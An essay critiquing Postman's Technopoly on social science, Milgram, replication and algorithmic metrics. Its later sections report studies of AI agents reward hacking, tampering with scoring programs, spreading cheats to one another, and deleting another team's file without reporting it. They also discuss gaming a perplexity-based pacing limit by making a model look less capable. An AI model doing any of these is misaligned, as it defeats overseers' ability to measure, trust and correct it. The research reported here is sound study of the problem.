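Postman defines science as the search for immutable and universal laws that govern processes, which excludes the study of practices by definition. The anthropologist Dwight Read (1994), in *Please, please Mr. Postman*, objected that even physics does not fit this description. He also pointed out that a weather forecaster may understand the weather well and still be wrong because the data are too coarse. Similarly, someone might understand winking in general without being able to explain a particular wink. Postman himself grants "a measure of regularity in human affairs", which is all that many social scientists look for.

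Postman also argues that people, unlike planets and kidneys, react to being studied, and he thinks this alone separates social science from science. Such reactions do make research harder. But patients also respond to the belief that a pill will help them, and medical researchers deal with this by giving some of them a dummy pill. Few people would call a drug trial unscientific for that reason.

Postman also says that counting and observing don't make a field a science. A housepainter and an artist both use paint but do different work, and bail bondsmen count murders without being scientists. This is true, but it leaves out experiments, in which researchers change one condition, keep the others the same and see whether the result changes. Postman's answer is that almost no experiment could show a social theory to be false. He relies on Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only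 if some possible observation would refute it. Believers in Freud's Oedipus complex can't say what evidence would count against it, and Postman thinks nearly all social theories are like this. He says they disappear because they are boring, not because they are refuted.

### Kinsey beside Lawrence

Postman argues instead that social research is a form of storytelling. He compares D. H. Lawrence, who told a story about the sexual life of one woman, Lady Chatterley, with Alfred Kinsey, who interviewed thousands of women and told a collective story in statistics. Kinsey wrote the questions, chose whom to interview and, Postman assumes, knew his theme from the start. Both men had a moral purpose, and Postman says no critical test could confirm or falsify either man's interpretation.

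But Postman also says that Kinsey, unlike Lawrence, "is limited by what they answered", and this difference matters more than he allows. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey published a long review of Kinsey's earlier book on men and criticized the way he had found his subjects. That criticism applies to Kinsey and not to Lawrence because Kinsey made claims about how common certain behavior was.

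Postman adapted much of this from his 1988 essay "Social Science as Moral Theology". In a passage that the blog post *The alternative is to remain a shriveled pseudo-science* (2018) reproduces, he calls the social sciences "subdivisions of moral theology" and says that Jesus was as keen a sociologist as Thorstein Veblen. The essay lists his own *Amusing Ourselves to Death* among books written to improve social life, so he counts himself among the moral storytellers. This answers a reader who may suspect that he refutes himself, since *Technopoly* is also a study of society and so, by his account, can discover nothing.

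This makes him consistent, but it doesn't excuse his factual claims. He warns in the same essay that most attempts at such work will be "unconvincing stories without credible documentation, sound logic, or persuasive argument". His own account of the Springfield Armory partly fails for lack of credible documentation.

### Milgram's obedience experiments

Postman's main example is the work of Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale. In 1961 and 1962 Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of memory. Each volunteer, as the "teacher", read out word pairs and was told to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake, rising by 15 volts each time to a maximum of 450. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter in a lab coat told him to go on. In the first version that Milgram reported, 26 of 40 men, or 65 percent,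 continued to 450 volts.

Postman says little about the other versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, list 23 of them, including these:

| What happened in this version | Teachers who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the teacher read the words | 37 of 40 |
| The teacher could hear the learner scream from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
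| The teacher held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left, and the teacher continued alone | 9 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The teacher chose the level of every shock | 1 of 40 |

Postman denies that anyone can seriously claim that accepting legitimate authority causes people to do what they are told, since 35 percent of Milgram's subjects refused. He is mistaken, because a cause can make something more likely without making it certain. Smoking causes lung cancer, though most smokers never get it. When the experimenter ordered subjects to increase the shocks, 25 of 40 reached the maximum, and when he let them choose the level, one did. Chance does not plausibly explain so large a gap.

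Milgram ran the versions one after another instead of randomly assigning people to them, which makes the comparison less reliable. But Haslam and colleagues pooled 740 participants from 21 versions and found eight features that influenced obedience, including whether the experimenter gave directions and whether he was a legitimate authority. The overall obedience rate was 43.6 percent, so Milgram's conclusion that most people will obey also needs qualifying.

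Elsewhere Postman reasons freely about causes. He feels "quite sure" that Milgram's numbers would have been different if the subjects had first read Hannah Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem*. A psychologist could test this causal prediction by giving the book to half the participants. Postman had also relied on Milgram's "agentic shift", in which people hand over responsibility to an authority, in chapter 7.

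Postman says that everyone from Maimonides to "your aunt and uncle" already knew what Milgram found, except the psychiatrists Milgram consulted, who expected about one person in a thousand to reach the end. But Milgram also asked a group of Yale seniors, and none of them expected more than 3 percent to do so, so an aunt and uncle might well have made the same mistake.

Postman is more convincing when he doubts that behavior in a laboratory tells us how people will act elsewhere. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone hospital nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug, and 21 of 22 set out to give it. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson used a familiar drug and let the nurses consult one another, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. So obedience does occur outside the laboratory, but we can't predict how much from Milgram's percentages.

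Later researchers have often found high rates of obedience. In 2009 Jerry Burger stopped his experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons, when 70 percent of his participants were willing to continue, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's version. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) used a computer-generated learner in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*. According to *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*, 6 of the 23 people who could see and hear the learner withdrew early, while all 11 who communicated only by text gave every shock. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that about 800 volunteers were ordered to send another person real shocks, and only 27 disobeyed.

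The strongest criticism of Milgram comes from his own archive at Yale. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an analysis of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions. Most of the obedient participants said they had continued because they believed the learner was not really being harmed. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy later examined recordings of 136 full sessions. They found that no obedient participant followed the whole five-step procedure throughout, and that obedient participants broke the rules in an average of 48.4 percent of their actions. Some read the next question aloud while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it.

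These findings lend some support to Postman's distinction between a wink and a blink. Two people may press the same switch, one because he trusts the experimenter not to let anyone get hurt and the other because he is too frightened to stop. Milgram counted both as obedient. But researchers discovered this problem by listening to recordings and counting, so they did not have to give up evidence to study what an action means.

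### The fear of death

At the start of the chapter, Postman mocks terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They proposed that people cope with the knowledge of death by holding on to a culture that gives their lives meaning. A reminder of death should therefore make people defend their culture more strongly. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. In 2010, Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 experiments and found an average effect of about three quarters of a standard deviation.

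*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) repeated the 1994 experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. About half of the labs followed a procedure developed with advice from the original authors, and the others worked without expert help. Neither group found the effect. The version published in 2022 used 1,550 participants from 17 labs, according to Lakens (2022), and estimated the effect at 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

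Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski replied in 2020 that the team had not followed its own preregistered plan. Some labs had recruited fewer people than the plan required, and after excluding those labs, they found an effect in the labs that had taken expert advice. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, then reanalyzed the data under many different rules for whom to include, and most of their analyses still gave evidence against the effect. One of the original authors had also said beforehand that they would not run the study then, because Donald Trump's election fell in the middle of it.

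Postman could say that this is exactly how a social theory escapes refutation. But natural scientists make similar moves. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, proposed another planet, and found Neptune in 1846. They did the same for Mercury, but the planet they proposed did not exist. An excuse is respectable if someone can check it, and psychologists can check this one by repeating the experiment in a quieter year with larger groups.

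Other tests have supported some parts of the theory but not others. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, asked people in 11 countries to write about either death or dental pain and then complete fragments such as "COFF _ _", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words. But the effect was stronger without a delay, the opposite of what most terror management theorists expect. The team also had to exclude people who already knew the theory, often from psychology classes. Unlike planets, people can learn about the research done on them, and Postman was right that this can interfere with it. But the researchers were able to ask participants whether they knew the theory.

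The failed prediction counts directly against his claim that such theories cannot be refuted. It also shows that the theory went beyond the commonplace he laughed at, that people fear death. Few would have guessed that writing about death for a few minutes would change people's opinion of an essayist, and this more surprising claim is the one now in doubt.

### Hundreds of replications

Postman's claim that social theories die of boredom was a fair description of how psychologists often behaved in 1992, when journals seldom published failed replications. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 psychology studies. Almost all the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did. The statistics blog Replication Index notes that the figure for social psychology was 25 percent.

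The newest project covers much more of social science. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. For about 49 percent of the papers, the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. The median correlation fell from .25 to .10, so a typical finding accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in an outcome in the original studies and 1 percent in the new ones. Some of the drop was to be expected because the team had selected only positive results. The success rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent across 13 definitions of success.

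Much of this supports Postman's low opinion of the field. If half the published findings fail to replicate and the rest are often weak, a newspaper reader has good reason to distrust the latest "discovery". When repeating a 2009 study that used President Obama as its example, the team also had to decide whether to keep Obama or switch to the current president. Chemists don't have this problem, and it is what Postman meant when he called social research "bound by time".

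But the projects' results also contradict his theory of *why* the field is weak. If no test could confirm or falsify social claims, the researchers could not have found that about half passed and half failed. Tyner and colleagues mention similar results in preclinical cancer biology, where the objects of study are indifferent to being studied. That points more to causes the two fields share, such as small samples and a preference for publishing positive results, than to anything special about human beings.

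### Can science say what is right?

Postman's moral argument doesn't depend on any of this. Even a perfect science of obedience could not establish when an authority is legitimate or when people ought to disobey it. His example of Scientism is Ronald Reagan, who said that he personally believed abortion was wrong but that science must tell us when a fetus enters life. Scientists can determine when a heart begins to beat, but whether that makes the fetus a person depends on what should count as a person, and Postman thinks scientists have no more authority to decide that than anyone else.

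Sam Harris took the opposite view in *The Moral Landscape* (2010). Harris, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, argues that moral questions are about the well-being of conscious creatures. He holds that well-being depends on facts about brains and the world, which science can study, so science can in principle answer moral questions. He asks readers to imagine a world in which every creature suffers as much as possible for as long as possible. He says that if anything is bad, this world is, and that any step away from it is an improvement.

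Most people would agree about that world, but that doesn't settle ordinary disputes. Suppose one policy leaves ten people with a well-being of 7 each, while another leaves nine of them with 8 and the tenth with 1. The second has the higher total, 73 against 70, but the first is far better for the worst-off person. Even with perfect measurements of all ten, we would not know which to choose. Harris replies that every science rests on values it can't prove, and that doctors don't have to justify caring about health before they treat people. The comparison helps him less than he thinks, because a doctor can say that an operation will probably add two painful years to a patient's life, but not whether the patient should want them.

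Postman is right that science alone cannot supply moral authority, though he sometimes writes as if evidence hardly mattered to moral questions. He complains that calling school segregation immoral was not enough, and that the courts had to see tests showing that it harmed black children. Segregation would indeed have been wrong even if the children's scores had been excellent. But the law at the time allowed "separate but equal" schools, so the lawyers had a practical reason to show that separate schools were unequal. People who already believe that children should not be harmed also need evidence of what harms them.

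Postman ends the chapter by asking whether the illusion of God, the illusion of Scientism, or no hope of an ultimate moral authority would serve people best. He doesn't answer there, but in a later essay in First Things, *Science and the Story that We Need*, he regrets the loss of "transcendent narratives to provide us with moral guidance". But needing a story doesn't make it true or good, and he says little about how to choose between rival ones. In *Technopoly* he writes that the stories of novelists and social researchers appeal through powerful language, deep explanations, relevant examples and credible themes. Bad stories can also appeal to a great many readers, as Thomas Dixon's *The Clansman* (1905), a novel that glorified the Ku Klux Klan, did.

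## Algorithmic scores, optimization targets and automated decisions

Postman had already complained in chapter 8 that television treated popularity as quality, so that a "good" program had come to mean one with high ratings. Executives liked to call their medium the most democratic institution in America, since viewers in effect vote every week on which shows survive. Postman replied that writers have always wanted an audience but also write because they have something to say, and that a writer who works only for ratings has no reason to think about tradition or taste.

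In later terms, the rating is both a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about, and an optimization target, a quantity someone is told to maximize. A network sells its audience to advertisers, so audience size is very close to what the network wants, and the network may not be confused at all. The rating is a poor proxy only for people who want good drama. The problem is partly a conflict between the network's interests and everyone else's, though Postman treats it as confusion about the word "good".

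Postman also anticipates the later debate in chapter 7, where he extends Milgram's "agentic shift" from human authorities to computers. People go from saying "we use the computer to calculate" to saying "the computer calculates", and a bank teller who says that the computers are down implies that nobody at the bank is to blame. Postman admits that as a university administrator he sometimes fell back on "The computer shows" when hard pressed, and that nobody ever answered "Garbage in, garbage out". He argues that people fail to ask who put the data in, for what purpose, for whose convenience and on what assumptions. Those are good questions, but his evidence that people don't ask them is mostly anecdote.

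### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Postman's account in *Technopoly* leaves out how measures can become unreliable once people act on them, a problem two earlier writers had described. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials rely on it for control. A year later the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote of social statistics that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was Richard Nixon's campaign against crime, during which police forces improved their figures by leaving crimes out or recording them as less serious ones.

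Postman's television writer has forgotten that quality and ratings are different things. Goodhart and Campbell explain how a measure can become unreliable even when nobody makes that mistake. In Postman's day, Nielsen measured local audiences mainly in a few "sweeps" months each year, and stations used the results to set their advertising prices. Networks therefore saved their miniseries and specials for those months, and the ratings overstated the audience for an ordinary week. Everyone in the business knew this, so Postman's remedy of making a technique visible would have changed nothing.

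A measure can also mislead when nobody is gaming it. Suppose a candidate's score *S* is their true value *T* plus an independent error *E*, both normally distributed around zero. The expected true value of someone who scores *s* is then

E[*T* | *S* = *s*] = *s* · var(*T*) / (var(*T*) + var(*E*))

If value and error have the same spread, the fraction is one half, so a candidate who scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is luck. An employer who hires the top scorers is selecting partly for error, and will find them less impressive than their scores. The score is still worth using, because someone with a 3 is better on average than someone with a 2. But if some candidates learn tricks that triple the variance of the error, a score of 3 implies an expected value of only 0.75.

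The normal distribution is an optimistic assumption here. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed that if very large errors are much more common than very large true values, the candidates with the most extreme scores may be no better on average than the rest. This problem is more serious when a computer does the selecting, because it can search millions of options for the highest score, while an employer might have only 50 applicants.

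### Better measures, or none

Many later critics of metrics want to improve them. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, argued in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that scoring systems do the most harm when they are opaque, widely used and damaging to the people they score. One of her examples is Sarah Wysocki, a Washington schoolteacher who lost her job in 2011 because a formula rated her students' progress as poor, even though her principal had given her good reviews. Wysocki suspected that teachers at her students' previous school had inflated their earlier scores. O'Neil calls models "opinions embedded in mathematics", which is close to what Postman meant by the ideology in a technique. But her main remedies are audits, openness and models with fairer goals.

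Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky also propose repairs in *Reliance on Metrics Is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2022). They point out that most current AI works by optimizing a metric, which makes it especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law. A video site that recommends whatever keeps people watching has much the same problem as the television networks Postman described, except that software continuously adjusts the recommendations for each viewer. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics at once, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people affected.

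The historian Jerry Muller takes a position in between. In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), he criticizes "metric fixation", the belief that numbers can replace experienced judgment and that rewards should depend on those numbers. He often accepts the measurements themselves but objects to tying pay or reputation to them. He describes surgeons who avoid difficult cases to protect their published success rates, but he approves of hospitals where doctors use the same kind of data among themselves to find and correct their mistakes.

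*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, is closer to Postman because it is about whether a whole class of systems should exist. These systems use machine learning to predict what a person will do and make a decision about them based on the prediction, for example when a court uses a forecast of rearrest. The paper lists seven recurring flaws, including a mismatch between what the system predicts and the institution's goal, and the difficulty of contesting a decision. It concludes that developers should have to show that such a system is legitimate before anyone uses it.

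The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen comes closest to Postman's point about television. He describes "value capture", in which someone with rich or still-forming values enters a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical version of them, and starts to follow the simple version instead. A person buys a fitness tracker to get healthier and ends up caring about the step count. Goodhart's law concerns the accuracy of the measure, but value capture changes the person's goal, so it can happen even if the measure stays accurate. Nguyen also explains better than Postman why institutions rely on numbers. Large institutions need information that makes sense to people who don't know the context, so they strip the context out. In *The Score* (2026), he compares such metrics with the scores in games, which players can enjoy pursuing partly because they can drop them when the game ends.

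None of this is evidence that Postman influenced these writers. Muller discusses Hayek and Oakeshott, whom Postman had also used, which is enough to explain some of the resemblance.

A Canadian college provides a recent example of the methods Postman disliked in his own workplace. For *This is not a data problem*, McConvey and Guha (2024) interviewed 33 people at Centennial College in Ontario, where McConvey works. The college used algorithms to forecast enrollment, and therefore revenue, and to identify students at risk. A vice president who had spent 20 years in corporate analytics thought colleges differed less from businesses than people suppose. If management began in a school, as Postman believed, it has now returned to education as a business method. The college also stored detailed student records with no definite purpose. McConvey and Guha found that, because the data had no clear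 owner, nobody was responsible for ensuring that its use matched students' expectations. This failure is less dramatic than an agentic shift, because nobody had taken on the responsibility in the first place.

### Health costs and exam grades

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score without using race, and patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. But black patients at that threshold had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same help.

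The bias arose because the algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a proxy for health. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but American hospitals and insurers spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because black patients had less access to care. A low predicted cost could therefore mean good health or poor access. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Working with the manufacturer, they tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent.

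Postman's questions about purpose and assumptions fit this case much better than Goodhart's law, which doesn't explain it because no patient was gaming the score and the proxy was wrong from the start. Anyone who asked what "risk" meant would have learned that it meant future spending. But asking would not have revealed how much harm that definition did. The researchers found that out by comparing the average health of black and white patients with the same score. Postman had seen no use in comparing the average scores of racial groups, but this bias would have been almost impossible to find without comparing group averages.

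England's exam grades in 2020 are a better example of the agentic shift. When the pandemic closed schools, the government canceled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's formula left out the predicted grades. Ofqual calculated a spread of grades from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted it for the current students' earlier exam results, and assigned the grades in rank order. An outstanding student at a school that rarely got top grades was therefore unlikely to receive one. Students in very small classes received their teachers' predicted grades, which tended to be generous, and private schools had more of these classes.

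The formula lowered about 39 percent of the grades teachers had given. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives. After four days of protest, the government let students keep their teachers' grades where these were higher. Prime Minister Boris Johnson later told pupils that "a mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. But the algorithm had done roughly what ministers asked it to do, keeping the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years.

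Johnson's phrase could have come from Postman's chapter. The public reaction fits the chapter less well, because people did not defer to the computer. Protesters blamed the education secretary, and the head of Ofqual resigned within two weeks. Returning to teachers' grades was not a neutral alternative. It raised the share of A and A* results in England to about 38 percent, from 25 percent the year before, which was hard on students from other years who had to compete with this one. No calculation could settle whether the formula's greater fairness between years should count for more than the teachers' greater fairness to some individuals.

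### Would people do better?

Comparing algorithms with an ideal judge makes them too easy to criticize. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing the forecasts of trained professionals with those of simple formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues looked at 136 such studies and found formulas substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent, depending on the analysis, and experts substantially more accurate in 6 to 16 percent. An expert who relies on experience may also weigh the same facts differently on different days, and nobody can inspect how the expert weighed them.

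Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied this argument to bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). New York judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. Using records of several hundred thousand cases, the researchers estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by defendants on release, including failure to return to court, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. The records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the team estimated this from differences between strict and lenient judges.

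These figures come from a simulation in which everyone follows the algorithm. Kentucky provided a more realistic test in 2011, when a new law required judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. The agentic shift is therefore not automatic, and people with authority and confidence in their own judgment may ignore a computer altogether, losing any benefit it might have brought.

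Wang and colleagues answer Meehl partly by pointing out that nobody predicts the course of a life well. In a 2020 study led by Matthew Salganik, 160 teams used thousands of facts about American families to predict outcomes such as a child's grades or an eviction. The best models did little better than a simple one with four variables. This is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises precision, but it doesn't favor human judgment, since a social worker faces the same uncertainty.

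A different form of Postman's question remains after the comparison, because even an accurate forecast may be the wrong reason for a decision. A man detained before trial on a forecast loses his freedom over something he has not done. The same is true if a judge detains him on a hunch, so the objection is to preventive detention, and replacing the algorithm with a person doesn't answer it.

### Agents that cheat

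AI developers now face Goodhart's law in their own products. They train models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. A model can then learn "reward hacking", passing the check without doing the task. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models do this when working as agents on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did it in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent.

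Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a cheating rate of 62.8 percent for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one of the failures it describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The definition of cheating also covers tampering with the scoring program. Neither a single percentage nor a ranking shows how serious each case was.

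Cheating can also spread among agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count, 33 percent cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94 percent cheated. On a new problem with no examples to copy, 70 percent of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

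Postman did not describe this failure. His techniques mislead people who have forgotten that a measure was only a measure, but the engineers who write a test for an agent know that passing it isn't the goal. Their difficulty is technical, because they can't write down everything they want and agents learn to exploit the gaps during training. In these experiments, one example was often enough to make a bad practice normal for the agents, without years of habit.

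Developers will also try to lower the cheating rate, and a model might learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating in the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in the records of its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds, because the model may miss some cases. Both organizations allow for the possibility that their measure can fail, as Postman wanted people to do.

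Postman's idea of the agentic shift also needs some revision here. He thought saying that a computer decides was a trick of grammar. That is fair for the A-level formula, in which officials had chosen every step, but less fair for an AI agent that deletes a file nobody told it to delete. The company that released the agent is still answerable for the agent's actions, because it chose to release something it could not fully predict.

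### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on AI development, based partly on a measure called perplexity. Pachocki (2026) suggested perplexity as a yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and eight days later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives a probability of one quarter to each word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Developers usually work with its logarithm, which they call pretraining loss.

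Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. OpenAI's figures suggest why its leaders want a way to slow development. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

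Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he objected that it misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example that supports the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Models also learn to exploit faulty checks during reinforcement learning, so the limit might encourage the cheating that Gray Swan measures.

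A company under this limit would want its model to look worse than it is, whereas a television network wants its rating to look higher than it should. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods during the pause and then advance very quickly once it ended. They still support the proposal, arguing that an imperfect limit would slow things down and could be improved.

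Postman would surely have noticed the title *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI calculated the figures on held-out material from its own codebase, so strictly speaking they measure how well a model predicts OpenAI's code. Treating them as amounts of intelligence would be reification. But perplexity is hardly an invisible technology, because its weaknesses have been discussed publicly. Pachocki himself listed four, including that it is difficult to compare across companies and misses progress outside pretraining, and his counterpart at a rival company published further objections within two weeks.

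Postman's questions are more useful for the part of the plan that has no number yet. Each limit would hold until the ability to understand and monitor AI reached a "concrete milestone". As Larsen and colleagues point out, the proposal doesn't specify who would choose that milestone or decide when developers have reached it. A lower perplexity would show that a model predicts text better, but not whether people have kept enough control over it or who is entitled to judge that.
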